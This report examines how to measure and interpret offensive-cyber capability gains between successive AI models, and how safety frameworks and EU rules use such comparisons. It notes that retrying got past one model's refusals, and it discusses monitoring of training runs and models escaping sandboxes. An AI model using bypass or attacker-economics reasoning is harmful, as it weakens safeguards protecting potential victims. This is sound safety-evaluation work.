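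Other studies have found similar rates with different tasks. AISI calculates a doubling time of 4.2 months from METR's software results since late 2024. Peters (2025), in *AI task length horizons in offensive cybersecurity*, found a doubling time of about five months. Lyptus Research, which tested ten security professionals, found doubling times of 5.7 months since 2024 and 9.8 months since 2019, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*.

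The horizons agree much less. Peters put the 50% success horizon of the best mid-2025 models at six minutes, and Lyptus put that of Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, at about three hours. That would be nearly five doublings in less than a year, more than twice as fast as either study's own trend. Differences in the tasks and human times probably account for much of the gap. Peters estimated all the human times and later, in *Extending cyber task horizons* (2025), named the single attempt per task as another limitation.

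### When a model solves the longest tasks

Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 rose well above AISI's trend, but the estimates of their horizons have very high upper limits. The longest task in the suite takes 12 hours, and only six take eight hours or more. Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt, even with the token limit. GPT-5.5 did the same on five and solved the sixth every time once AISI removed the limit.

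To find an 80% horizon, the evaluator needs tasks long enough that the model's success rate starts to fall. Suppose that β is 1, that the six long tasks each take ten hours, and that the model gets one attempt at each. A model with an 80% horizon of 20 hours would solve all six about 49% of the time, and one with a horizon of 200 hours would do so about 93% of the time. Six successes therefore barely distinguish a 20-hour horizon from a 200-hour one. They are better evidence against a short horizon, since a model with an 80% horizon of two hours would solve all six less than 1% of the time.

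More long tasks would help. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) raised the number of tasks lasting at least eight hours from 14 to 31, and the upper limit for Claude Opus 4.5 fell from 4.4 to 2.3 times the estimate. But METR had timed people on only five of the 31, and its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* still warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. AISI's suite would probably be even less reliable for the two Astra models, which later solved AISI's hardest range in every completed run.

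### Inferring difficulty from the models' results

Item response theory, which comes from educational testing, removes the need for human times. Examiners use it to estimate each student's ability and each question's difficulty from the same set of answers. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) uses the simplest version. If a model has ability θ and a task has difficulty δ, then

probability of success = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(δ − θ))

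This is METR's curve with β fixed at 1, the logarithm of the horizon as the ability, and the logarithm of the human time as the difficulty. CAISI's software estimates the abilities and difficulties together, with no difficulties set in advance, by finding the values that best fit the recorded successes and failures. The fit depends only on the differences between these values, so the zero point is arbitrary.

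CAISI publishes the abilities on a point scale, where a gain of 400 points means ten times the odds of success and a gain of about 120 points means twice the odds.

The method can connect models that took different tests. In an invented example, the predecessor solves 50% of suite A and 10% of suite B, while the new model takes only suite B and solves 30%. If the tasks within each suite are equally hard, the odds of solving a suite B task have risen from 1/9 to 3/7, a factor of 3.9, or about 234 points. Applying the same factor to suite A gives the new model a predicted score of 79%. That prediction will be wrong if the new model has improved only at the skills that suite B tests.

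*BRIDGE* (2026) links the two approaches by inferring task difficulty from models' results and converting it into human time. An evaluator can then estimate horizons without timing people on every new task. It found that the horizon at 50% success doubled about every six months. The conversion still needs some trustworthy human times to start from.

### How CAISI's cyber scale is put together

CAISI fits its cyber scale to results from ExploitBench, its own CTF-Archive (285 difficult capture-the-flag tasks), and the older Cybench and CVE-Bench. On this scale, GLM-5.2 is close to Claude Opus 4.6. GLM-5.2 is an open-weight model (one that anyone can download and run) from the Chinese company Z.ai.

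A single ability score can be misleading when models have different strengths, as Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 do in CAISI's results.

| Benchmark | Mythos Preview | GPT-5.5 | Difference (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench | 57.2% | 40.7% | +16.5 |
| CTF-Archive | 65.6% | 70.5% | −4.9 |

Mythos Preview is clearly better at exploiting browser flaws. GPT-5.5 may be slightly better at the other tasks, although chance could explain that gap. The overall ranking depends on how the evaluator counts tasks, because this version of item response theory ranks models that took the same tasks by their total successes. GPT-5.5 leads by about 218 to 210 if each of the 41 browser flaws counts as one task, but Mythos Preview leads by about 562 to 468 if each of the 16 steps per flaw counts separately. Neither method is obviously right, so evaluators should state which one they used.

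The method also lets CAISI estimate a model's score on a benchmark without running every task. It ran DeepSeek V4 Pro on only some of the CTF-Archive tasks and inferred a score of 32% for the whole set. This saves money, but an inferred score comes from the fitted statistical model and so cannot be independent evidence for that fit.

UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) used even less data. It placed Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, on the scale using ExploitBench alone, and gave it a wider interval than the other models. That interval accounts for chance variation on 41 tasks, but not for the possibility that Kimi K3 is unusually good or bad at exploiting browser flaws compared with other kinds of hacking. The model never achieved full code execution on ExploitBench, yet it completed the simulated network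 The Last Ones in one of ten attempts.

### Epoch AI's index of public benchmarks

Epoch AI compiled published scores from about fifteen cyber benchmarks to find out whether Mythos Preview was as large an advance as Anthropic had suggested. It adapted the method behind its *Epoch Capabilities Index*, which combines many benchmarks into one scale of general capability. For the cyber version, it used each benchmark's overall score instead of the results for individual tasks.

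Epoch AI found that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% interval of three to 13 months. GPT-5.5 was two to three months ahead, with an interval of one to five months. The lower limit for Mythos Preview is above zero, so it was probably a real jump above the trend.

Much of the lead came from ExploitGym, ExploitBench, AISI's cyber ranges and SCONE-Bench, Anthropic's test of attacks on smart contracts. The index therefore mostly measures how well models exploit flaws. Epoch AI found no unsaturated benchmark for discovering flaws in source code, and it was much less sure that Mythos Preview had advanced at discovery. Serious flaws recorded at 21 organisations were 142% above their 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May, but spending on finding flaws had also jumped, with Anthropic offering up to $100 million in credits for its models. Earlier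 models might have found many of the same flaws with the same spending.

Before combining the scores, Epoch AI set a maximum for each benchmark. ExploitGym estimates that only 60% to 70% of its flaws could let an attacker take full control, so Epoch AI set that maximum at 65%. It reports that its findings were not sensitive to this choice as long as the maximum was at least 50%. The choice can matter more when measuring a single small gain on one benchmark. On a scale like CAISI's, GPT-5.5-Cyber's gain over GPT-5.5 on ExploitGym, from 25.95% to 39.5%, is worth about 108 points if the maximum is 100%, 147 if it is 65%, and 217 if it is 50%.

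The published scores also have many gaps. Some benchmarks had results only for an early version of Mythos Preview, which was close to GPT-5.5, and others only for the stronger version released in April. Epoch AI kept the two versions separate. It could not use the April version's three successes on the range Cooling Tower, because AISI had not published the average number of steps completed. Developers also choose which scores to publish and may leave out the weak ones. Stanford AIMS Lab advises that when results are systematically missing, the analysis should account for why.

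When two models share no tests, their comparison depends on other models that link them, and each link adds error. If a third model scores 100 points above the predecessor and 100 points below the new model, each with a margin of error of 50, the total gain is 200 points with a margin of about 71. A link can also become invalid without anyone noticing. Irregular confirmed to Epoch AI that different developers' scores on CyScenarioBench were comparable, but by November Anthropic warned that its own scores and OpenAI's came from different tasks.

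### Turning points into months

To convert a gain into months, the evaluator divides it by the number of points that the best models usually gain per month. To find how many months a model is ahead of the trend, the evaluator divides the gap between its score and the trend line on its release date by the same number. If a model comes out two months after its predecessor and both are exactly on the trend line, it has gained two months but is zero months ahead of the trend.

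For time horizons, the number of months is the doubling time multiplied by log₂ of the ratio between the two horizons, so it depends heavily on which doubling time the evaluator uses. The last column below uses METR's software trend since 2023, for which *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) gives a doubling time of 131 days.

| Increase in horizon | AISI, November 2025 (8 months) | AISI, February 2026 (4.7 months) | METR (4.3 months) |
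|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 2.1 months | 1.2 months | 1.1 months |
| 50% | 4.7 | 2.7 | 2.5 |
| 100% | 8.0 | 4.7 | 4.3 |

The 95% interval for METR's doubling time is 107 to 161 days, so a 50% increase in time horizon corresponds to between 2.1 and 3.1 months of progress, even if the evaluator knows the increase exactly. The increase is usually less certain than the doubling time. An interval from half to double the estimated horizon spans more than four months in each direction on METR's trend.

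The two errors, each taken as a percentage of its estimate, combine roughly as the square root of the sum of their squares. If the best models gain 30 points a month, with a margin of six, and a new model gains 60 points, with a margin of 40, the gain is worth 2.0 months. The margin on that estimate is 1.3 months from the score alone and 1.4 with the trend's uncertainty included. For a gain of 210 points with the same margin of 40, the estimate is 7.0 months, and including the trend's uncertainty raises the margin from 1.3 months to 1.9. For small gains, then, measuring the two models more precisely helps much more than improving the trend line.

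Dividing by an uncertain rate of progress also stretches the upper end of the interval, because the same number of points equals many more months if the trend is slow. This may partly explain why Epoch AI's interval for Mythos Preview extends six months above the estimate but only four below it.

A trend line fitted to few models can also be misread. The shaded band around CAISI's line shows where the line itself could plausibly lie. Individual models scatter more widely, so a model just above the band is not necessarily unusual. With eight evenly spaced models, for example, the band at the next release date extends about 2.5 standard deviations from the line (measured by the scatter of the models around it), but a new model would have to be about 3.1 standard deviations above the line to fall outside the 95% range for a single model. A new model's lead over the trend also looks smaller if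 the model was included when fitting the line. When AISI included Mythos Preview in METR's results, the doubling time shortened from 4.2 months to four.

Evaluators can avoid the trend line by finding an earlier model with a similar score and counting the months between the two releases. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* did this for GLM-5.2. On narrow tasks, the model matched Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. On The Last Ones, it got only as far as Opus 4.5, released almost seven months earlier. This method is easy to explain, but it cannot measure a difference smaller than the gap between releases, and the result still depends on the test.

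More recently, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* used Epoch AI's cyber index to place GLM-5.3, Z.ai's newer model, level with the best closed models of six to seven months earlier. Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported this result in *The Epoch Brief* in October. Epoch AI and AISI used different tests and methods, so the result does not show that the gap has grown since AISI estimated it at four to seven months.

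When both models can be run on the same tasks, the report should keep the paired difference as its main result and give the equivalent in months as context. The evaluator should fit both models on one scale, then repeat the analysis leaving out one benchmark at a time. If a two-month gain disappears without ExploitBench, the report should describe it as a gain in exploiting browser flaws.

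## What a difference in scores says about real attacks

An evaluator can measure a gain precisely and convert it into months of progress without learning how much more damage attackers could do. A five-point gain in score can nearly double the success rate of a whole attack or leave it unchanged, depending on which steps improve and what else the attacker needs.

### When steps multiply

Suppose an attack has ten steps, each step succeeds or fails independently, and a single failure ends the attack. If the model completes each step 90% of the time, the attack succeeds 35% of the time (0.9 to the tenth power). Raising the success rate of each step to 95% raises that of the attack to 60%. A gain of similar size from a different starting rate can have a very different effect.

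| Change | Average success per step | Whole attack |
|---|---|---|
| All ten steps rise from 90% to 95% | +5 points | 35% to 60% |
| All ten steps rise from 50% to 55% | +5 points | 0.1% to 0.25% |
| Nine steps rise from 90% to 95%, one stays at 0% | +4.5 points | 0% to 0% |
| Nine steps stay at 90%, one rises from 0% to 20% | +2 points | 0% to 8% |

The last change adds the least to the average score, but it is the only one that makes an impossible attack possible.

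Steps in a real attack are rarely independent. In the extreme case, a model that completes the first step might always complete the rest, and the first change in the table would raise the success rate of the whole attack only from 90% to 95%. Retrying also shrinks the effect. With two independent tries at each step, the whole attack would succeed 90% of the time at the lower per-step rate and 98% at the higher one. A model that always fails alone because it never completes one step can still be useful to a skilled attacker who can do that step.

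### From a crash to a working exploit

Xiao, Abbott and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring LLMs’ impact on N-day exploits*, tested several of Anthropic's models on flaws that software makers had already repaired. Such flaws remain dangerous until users install the repair, and attackers can study the repair to find the flaw. The models worked on 18 flaws in Firefox's JavaScript engine and 21 in the Windows kernel, the core of the operating system. They first had to crash the unrepaired software, then turn the flaw into an exploit. A Firefox exploit had to run the attacker's code, and a Windows exploit had to take full control of the machine. The models ran with safeguards off and had three attempts at each stage.

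| Result | Claude Opus 4.8 | Mythos Preview | Difference (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firefox: crash | 11 of 18 | 14 of 18 | +17 |
| Firefox: working exploit | 2 of 18 | 8 of 18 | +33 |
| Windows: crash | 15 of 21 | 18 of 21 | +14 |
| Windows: full control | 0 of 21 | 8 of 21 | +38 |

A test that scored only crashes, as CyberGym does, would have missed most of the gap. If Mythos Preview crashed Windows through every flaw that Opus 4.8 did and three more, the difference in crashes has p = 0.25 by McNemar's exact test, while the difference in full control has p = 0.008. In several attempts, Opus 4.8 read and wrote protected memory and found where the kernel was loaded, but it never combined these abilities into full control, so its score for full control was zero.

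Exploits do not rise in fixed proportion to crashes. From Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.8, the number of Firefox flaws that the models could use to cause a crash rose by nine, and the number they could exploit rose by two. From Opus 4.8 to Mythos Preview, crashes rose by three and exploits by six. An evaluator extrapolating from the older pair of models would have expected three more crashes to bring at most one more exploit.

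The Firefox test used only the JavaScript engine, so a real attacker would still have to escape the browser's sandbox. Neither test required the models to choose targets, deliver the exploit or avoid detection.

### Severity, novelty and what the predecessor could find

A single critical flaw in widely used software can matter more than dozens of minor ones, but it counts as one success in most tests. Evaluators therefore look at how serious the new model's findings are, whether they were already known, and whether the previous model could have found them.

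Irregular did this for GPT-5.6 Sol, which solved more FrontierCyber challenges than GPT-5.5. One of the previously unknown flaws it found let someone with a read-only database account run commands on the server. Irregular estimated that an experienced practitioner would need several days to find and exploit it. But GPT-5.5 had also found the most severe flaws in the evaluation, so Irregular concluded that the previous generation already had this capability.

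This check can also reveal a gain that is hard to see in the success rate, since finding one new critical flaw hardly changes a score based on 200 challenges. But one discovery may be luck, so it is better treated as a reason for a targeted test. If each model makes 20 fresh attempts and the predecessor never finds the flaw, the new model must find it at least five times for the difference to be significant (p = 0.047 by Fisher's exact test). The predecessor must also start with the same information. Epoch AI cites a claim by the startup AISLE that even some small open models could recognise several flaws Anthropic had used to showcase Mythos Preview, but recognising a flaw in a short piece of code is much easier than finding it in a whole program.

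Severity ratings designed for human attackers can mislead as well. Microsoft had rated 14 of the 21 Windows flaws as less likely or unlikely to be exploited. Mythos Preview caused crashes with 13 of those 14 and took full control through one that Microsoft had rated unlikely to be exploited.

Small differences between models may matter less than how people use them when the task is finding flaws rather than exploiting them. The UK government's *When AI leaves the lab* reports that many frontier and near-frontier models are about equally good at scanning code when the tasks and the software around the models are well designed. When AISI ran several models against a test copy of its own systems, every model found problems worth fixing. On curl, a heavily audited program that developers had already checked with several AI tools, Mythos Preview found one low-severity flaw and raised four false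 alarms.

Epoch AI nevertheless thinks Mythos Preview raises fewer false alarms than earlier models and is better at judging severity. A success rate usually misses this kind of gain because false alarms don't lower it. The number of false alarms per real flaw would show the gain, and it matters for real attacks because attackers waste time on false alarms too.

### Cost, time and reliability

Cost per success can keep falling after a score has reached its maximum, as it did for the two Astra models on Zero Energy. This measure is harder to interpret when the models solve different tasks. Suppose the predecessor solves ten tasks at $10 each, while the new model solves the same ten at $8 each and five harder ones at $50 each. The new model's average cost per success is $22, compared with $10 for the predecessor, although the new model is cheaper on every task both solve.

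This effect may explain why Irregular found that GPT-5.6 Sol cost about as much per success as GPT-5.5, or slightly more. AISI avoids the problem by comparing costs only on tasks that both models always solve, but that leaves out the tasks where a new model is most likely to have improved. A report can give both figures and include the money spent on failed attempts.

In the Windows tests, Mythos Preview's eight exploits cost $15,700, or about $2,000 each. A reduction to $1,500 would mean little to a government agency, but it could make an attack profitable for a criminal who expects to earn $1,800 from it.

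How much attackers gain from developing exploits faster depends on how quickly defenders patch. Mythos Preview produced its first Firefox exploit in just under an hour and all eight in about 12 hours, counting only the fastest of three attempts at each stage. Microsoft's Autopatch service typically takes seven days to offer a Windows patch to 90% of the devices it manages, and it forces them to restart on day 11. A model that cuts exploit development from 14 days to five therefore lets attackers use an exploit before the rollout ends instead of after it. A cut from 12 hours to six helps them much less, because the exploit is ready days before the rollout ends either way.

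Reliability is the measure most closely connected to the chain calculation. When Xiao and colleagues gave three models 50 attempts at crashing Firefox through each flaw, Mythos Preview succeeded every time on seven flaws, while Opus 4.8 and Opus 4.6 each did so on one. Because the two Opus models tied on this count, average success rates per flaw are a better guide to small gains. Even a model that succeeds 50 times out of 50 could have a true success rate as low as 93%, so an attack with ten such steps could succeed anywhere from 48% to 100% of the time.

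### How much skill a human has to add

Two models can both fail a task alone even though one needs much less help. Anthropic saw the need for help fall in an earlier generation. According to Schneier on Security's *AIs are Getting Better at Finding and Exploiting Internet Vulnerabilities*, Claude Sonnet 4.5 could break into a minority of test networks with standard tools, whereas previous models needed a custom toolkit. Tests that gave every model the toolkit would not have shown this difference.

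Controlled studies measure more directly how much AI helps people. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes a randomised trial run for AISI with 157 people between September 2025 and January 2026. All attempted three attack chains, and half could use AI models such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1. On the easiest chain, AI access raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points for novices and five points for people with technical skills. Hardly anyone finished the harder chains with or without AI, and most of the estimated gains were not statistically significant. Model refusals also hindered half of the people with AI access.

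A trial of this size cannot measure the difference between two successive models. If half of the control group succeeded, comparing all 157 people would reliably detect only gains of about 22 percentage points or more. Detecting a five-point gain would take over 3,000 people.

The results also went out of date quickly. Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026), in *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, gave the same challenges to Anthropic's Claude Code running Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6. The agents solved each one in under an hour, and all of them together for less than $20. The prompts contained no meaningful security knowledge, and a person only had to deal with stalled processes. Participants in the trial had used chatbots and had eight hours. The improvement therefore reflects both stronger models and the change from chatbot to agent, and these results don't show how much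 each contributed.

*Beyond Automation* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a smaller study, found a much larger benefit for experienced people. It paired 40 penetration testers (people who attack systems with the owner's permission), mainly by experience. One person in each pair could use Claude Code with a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Everyone had eight hours to attack the same network, and experts gave each finding one to eight points for severity.

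| | Human alone | Human with AI | AI alone (one run) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average number of findings | 5.6 | 15.3 | 22 |
| Average severity score | 26.8 | 66.0 | 76 |
| Reached the internal network | 3 of 20 | 13 of 20 | No |

The two groups differed significantly in how often they reached the internal network, however the successes were distributed among the pairs (p = 0.02 at worst). The AI alone scored above the average of both groups without getting past the outer part of the network, so even a score weighted by severity can be high when a step is missing. But a single failed run is weak evidence that the AI could never have reached the internal network.

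People with AI intervened 1,131 times, or about 57 times each, most often while extending an attack from machines they had already broken into. Evaluators could measure this need for help sensitively by preparing a fixed series of hints and recording how many each model needs. If the predecessor needs three hints and the new model needs one, both would score zero without hints, but the new model would need less help from the attacker.

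### Targets with active defenders

Real companies may notice an attack and respond, but most test networks do not. *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments in which an AI agent attacked simulated networks with and without AI defenders. The defenders closed weaknesses, watched for intrusions and reacted during the attack.

| Network | Attacker's result without defenders | With the best defence tested |
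|---|---|---|
| 6 machines | All flags | No flags |
| 30 machines | All flags | No flags |
| Military intelligence scenario | 16 machines | None |
| Company scenario | 11 machines | About 6 |

In the company scenario, the attacker also progressed only a third as fast. But the result depended on the defender. A smaller model defending the same network detected the attacker ten times sooner, yet it failed to change compromised passwords and locked itself out. The attacker again took over 11 machines.

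These defenders had some advantages over a real security team. In one arrangement, a single agent had full control of every machine, and there was no real business to disrupt. David Chismon of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) has warned that defenders cannot yet use AI as freely as attackers can, as reported in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026). Most of the researchers behind the experiment work for security companies with a commercial interest in this kind of testing.

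Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues expect defended ranges to stay difficult because better models will help both sides. That holds only if defenders get the better model at about the same time and use it well. Their design measures how much defences reduce an attacker's success, but not whether they narrow or widen the gap between a model and its successor. To find out, an evaluator would have to run both models against the same defender. If the defender blocks both completely, the test can't distinguish them, just as it couldn't if both always succeeded, so the evaluator may need defences of several strengths.

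### What attackers can already use

The harm a release adds is the difference between what attackers can do with the new model and what they could have done without it. If similar models are already available, a small gain adds little. AISI found that leading open-weight models trail the best closed ones by four to seven months. The gap was six to ten months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025. At AISI's doubling time of 4.7 months, a lag of four to seven months means that the best closed models can complete tasks about 1.8 to 2.8 times as long as those open-weight models can.

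The predecessor is the right baseline only if attackers can already use it. Suppose a developer offers a powerful model only to approved defenders, then releases a successor to everyone that scores two points higher. Most attackers may gain much more than two points, because they are switching from the best model they could get before, which may be several months behind. Safeguards also affect which model attackers choose. If the developer monitors use of the new model, many attackers will prefer an unmonitored open-weight model that is nearly as capable.

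A further release can still do harm when the capability is already available elsewhere. AISI describes the lag before open-weight models catch up as time for defenders with access to the best closed models to find and repair weaknesses. If an open-weight model would have caught up in five months and another developer releases an equivalent after three, defenders lose two months. An open-weight release is also permanent, and users can remove the model's safeguards. AISI got past DeepSeek V4-Pro's occasional refusals just by trying again.

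Models with similar average scores may also have different skills. GLM-5.2, for instance, lagged further behind on a simulated network than on short tasks. AISI warns that its results do not predict how soon open models will match Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. If every developer defends a release by pointing to its competitors' latest model, each release becomes a reason for the next. Similar drift occurs when evaluators compare each model only with the one before.

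The counterfactual argument is convincing for a small update to a monitored model whose predecessor attackers can already use. It is much weaker when a developer releases a model's weights or opens a restricted model to the public, even if the new model barely outscores the old one.

Recent attacks support both sides of this dispute. *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that the NCSC had seen the increase since September. The agency attributed the attackers' low costs largely to widely available attack software, combined with cheap open models or illegally resold model access. Attackers evidently use whatever they can get, including open models, but the illegal resale suggests that access to closed models is still worth paying for.

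### Do benchmark gains overstate or understate the danger?

Benchmark gains may overstate the danger because test networks often have known weaknesses and no one monitoring them, whereas an attack that sets off an alarm in a real company may be stopped. Irregular found that GPT-5.6 Sol still had clear limitations in attacking hardened targets and avoiding detection. The attacks that the NCSC reported in November were easy to detect and exploited no new kinds of weakness, and ordinary security practice could have prevented nearly all of them. As of September, software makers had been issuing patches at record rates for months without a comparable rise in attacks.

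Tests limit effort in ways that attackers need not. The Firefox tests stopped each attempt at three million tokens, which may have hidden part of the newer models' advantage. Attackers can also make up for a weaker model with repeated attempts. For tasks that Claude Opus 4.5 and DeepSeek V4-Pro both always solved, AISI calculated costs of $12.50 per task with Opus and $0.28 with DeepSeek at the developers' advertised prices. An attacker could therefore make 44 attempts with DeepSeek for the price of one with Opus. If the attempts were independent, a 10% chance of success on each would give a 99% chance of at least one success in 44. Harder tasks would use more tokens and reduce this advantage.

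Attackers can also spread their attempts over many targets. If a model breaks into 1% of 10,000 neglected systems and its successor breaks into 1.5%, the gain of half a percentage point means 50 more victims. The same gain would hardly help an attacker who wants to break into one closely monitored bank.

Benchmark gains are therefore more likely to understate the danger to the many organisations that are slow to install security patches, and to overstate it for well-monitored networks. The NCSC's evidence so far mostly concerns the first group. In its annual review, *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), the agency expects AI to increase attackers' speed, scale and efficiency more than it changes their goals.

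Evaluators can use one simulated network to record how often each model succeeds with unlimited retries and how often it succeeds before the first alert. If a new model improves only on the first measure, the added threat is mainly to unmonitored networks.

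## What safety policies and laws ask of a comparison

Safety policies and laws require measures such as stronger safeguards, a new risk assessment or a public report, depending on a model's capability. Some rules are absolute and apply when a model reaches a defined level of capability, however strong its predecessor was. Others are relative and apply when a model is more capable than one already assessed. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve developers with published policies, and the largest developers use both kinds of rule.

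The same results can satisfy a relative rule but not an absolute one, or the reverse. Suppose an evaluator has decided that a score of 50% on a suite of 1,500 tasks indicates a dangerous level. The predecessor scored 47%, with a 95% interval of 44.5% to 49.5%, so the evaluator ruled that level out. The new model scores 49%, with an interval of 46.5% to 51.5%, so the evaluator can no longer rule it out. If the two models' outcomes differ on 20% of tasks, however, the two-point gain is not statistically significant, and the evaluator can show that it is below five points. A relative rule would treat the new model as roughly equal to the old one, but a cautious absolute rule would treat it as having reached the dangerous level. Conversely, a rise from 10% to 25% would be a large gain but would leave the model far below that level.

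The two kinds of rule also place different requirements on a test. For an absolute rule, the evaluator needs to elicit the best performance anyone could get from the model, and needs reason to think the score corresponds to the level in the policy. If the evaluator uses a weak scaffold, the model looks safer than it is. Under a relative rule, a weak scaffold lowers both models' scores, so part of the error cancels. But the evaluator needs paired results under matched conditions, and enough tasks to measure a gap of a few points.

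### OpenAI's High and Critical thresholds

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two absolute thresholds for hacking ability.

| | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| What the model can do | It "removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations", for example by automating whole attacks on "reasonably hardened targets" or by automating the discovery and exploitation of useful flaws | Without human help, it develops "functional zero-day exploits of all severity levels" in many hardened critical systems, or it devises and carries out new kinds of attack on hardened targets from a high-level goal |
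| When OpenAI needs safeguards | Before external release and large-scale internal use | During development as well |

Neither definition contains a number, so an evaluator has to decide how hardened a "reasonably hardened" target is and how many systems count as "many". OpenAI partly addresses this with "indicative thresholds", which are scores on automated tests that it chooses in advance as signs that a model may have reached a level. The company's Safety Advisory Group, an internal group of leaders, weighs the scores along with other evidence and can ask for deeper testing by experts. The group then makes a recommendation to OpenAI's leadership, which makes the decision.

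OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026 to meet legal requirements, turns the thresholds into tiers with similar wording. It explains that some tests can help rule out a tier, but a high score does not prove that a model has reached it. A saturated test therefore can't rule out any tier. OpenAI has treated models as having crossed a threshold when it could not rule that out, so an uninformative test leads to stricter safeguards. The same test has the opposite effect under a relative rule triggered only by a significant gain.

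The *Preparedness Framework* also has relative rules, which help decide what OpenAI must assess. It covers every frontier model that OpenAI plans to release externally, as well as incremental updates with "unexpectedly significant increases in capability". Read literally, the word "unexpectedly" would exclude an update with a large gain that OpenAI had predicted, although the framework's general rule would still cover the update if it might reach a new threshold. Fine-tuned or compressed versions of a model below the High threshold ordinarily need no additional safety measures unless there is reason to suspect a significant gain.

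Critical is the framework's highest cyber threshold, so once a model has reached it, the remaining question about a stronger successor is whether the safeguards are still good enough. The answer depends partly on the difference in capability, but the framework doesn't specify how large a gain should prompt new safeguards.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 2026) announced that the company would revise the framework. It also described a new relative rule, under which OpenAI now monitors all reinforcement learning and all tool-using evaluations for models "of Sol capability or higher". The monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the work it monitors, so a model's position relative to Sol affects how much computing power its development needs. The announcement does not name the tests that determine whether a model has reached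 Sol's level. A model that is worse than Sol on average but better at escaping from sandboxes would be hard to classify.

### Anthropic's policy and its relative trigger

The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) effective from July has no formal threshold for hacking. Its four thresholds cover known chemical and biological weapons, novel ones, misaligned AI systems in high-stakes settings, and automated research. Anthropic would consider the automated research threshold met if it observed or expected "double the rate of progress" in AI capabilities, plausibly because of automation, with further acceleration likely.

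Anthropic's Frontier Compliance Framework, which it published to comply with California law, sorts models into tiers for cyber offence and other risks. The *Responsible Scaling Policy*, which Anthropic describes as its voluntary policy, has no tiers for cyber offence.

Under its safety policy, Anthropic publishes a general risk report every three to six months, rather than with every release. Between reports, it must publish a separate analysis if it publicly releases a model "significantly more capable" than every model whose risks it has already analysed in public. The policy gives no number for "significantly". It also refers to analyses of weapons, misalignment and automated research, so it is unclear whether a model that improved only at hacking would trigger the rule.

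Anthropic's comparison is with all previously analysed models, and the immediate predecessor may not be the strongest of them. If the predecessor was a cheaper or specialised version, the evaluator should use the most capable analysed model as the reference. The reference also rises as Anthropic analyses more models, so small gains can add up, though the regular reports provide a check on this.

From October 2024 to February 2026, Anthropic's policy required a comprehensive assessment when a model was "notably more capable" than the last model to have had one. This meant a fourfold increase in effective compute or six months of accumulated improvements made after the main training. Effective compute is the amount of computation used in training, adjusted for more efficient methods. For example, using twice the computation with methods that are twice as efficient is a fourfold increase.

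The current policy's example of a year's progress is a threefold increase in both computation and efficiency, or a ninefold increase in effective compute. At that rate, effective compute would grow fourfold in about 7.6 months, so the six-month limit would usually have come first.

If a rule is based on effective compute, a developer can estimate the figure before running any hacking tests, and the choice of tasks does not affect it. But effective compute measures what went into a model rather than what the model can do. The specialised training behind GPT-5.5-Cyber's 13.6-point gain on *ExploitGym*, for instance, is unlikely to have quadrupled effective compute.

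### The EU's "similarly safe or safer" models

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025) offers developers a way to show that they comply with the AI Act. It relaxes some duties for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. The reference model must generally have passed a full risk assessment or have been on the market before the code appeared.

METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template for developers, relaxes two requirements for models with this status. A developer would normally repeat the full risk assessment of its most capable models every six months and give independent evaluators access to them. It can skip the repeat assessment if the model is similarly safe or safer for every identified risk, and it need not provide outside access for the risks where the model qualifies. A model that matches the reference model at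 hacking but is better at designing biological weapons would still need the six-monthly assessment.

OpenAI applies the same exemption to the six-monthly updates of its reports to the EU. It will also skip an update if the model's capabilities have not materially changed, or if it plans to release a more capable model in less than a month. A developer that releases a model every nine weeks is less than a month from its next release almost half the time.

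To qualify, a model has to meet three conditions:

- The developer foresees no materially different way in which the model could cause the harm in question.
- On relevant, up-to-date and lightweight benchmarks, the model's scores are all lower than or equal to those of the reference, within a negligible margin of error. The developer may disregard minor gains in capability that do not materially increase the risk.
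- No known difference in the model's design, abilities, tendencies or safeguards is likely to raise the risk, and the developer has no other reason to expect an increase.

The developer must also allow for measurement error and missing information by including a sufficiently wide safety margin.

The benchmark condition can be read in very different ways on a small suite. A lenient evaluator would accept any score that is not significantly higher than the reference score. A strict evaluator would include the safety margin and accept the model only if the upper limit for its gain were zero or less. The table shows the effect of each reading, assuming that the two models' results differ on 20% of tasks and that each model attempts each task once. The strict column uses a one-sided 5% level.

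| Suite | Margin of error (points) | Lenient rule: chance that a model with a true gain of 5 points passes | Strict rule: how far below the reference the model must score (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybench, 40 tasks | 13.9 | 89% | 11.6 |
| FrontierCyber, 226 challenges | 5.8 | 61% | 4.9 |
| ExploitGym, 869 tasks | 3.0 | 9% | 2.5 |
| CyberGym, 1,507 tasks | 2.3 | 1% | 1.9 |

Under the lenient rule, a model five points better than the reference would usually pass as equal on Cybench, whose minimum detectable difference is about 20 points. But under the strict rule, a model exactly as capable as the reference would pass only 5% of the time on any of these suites.

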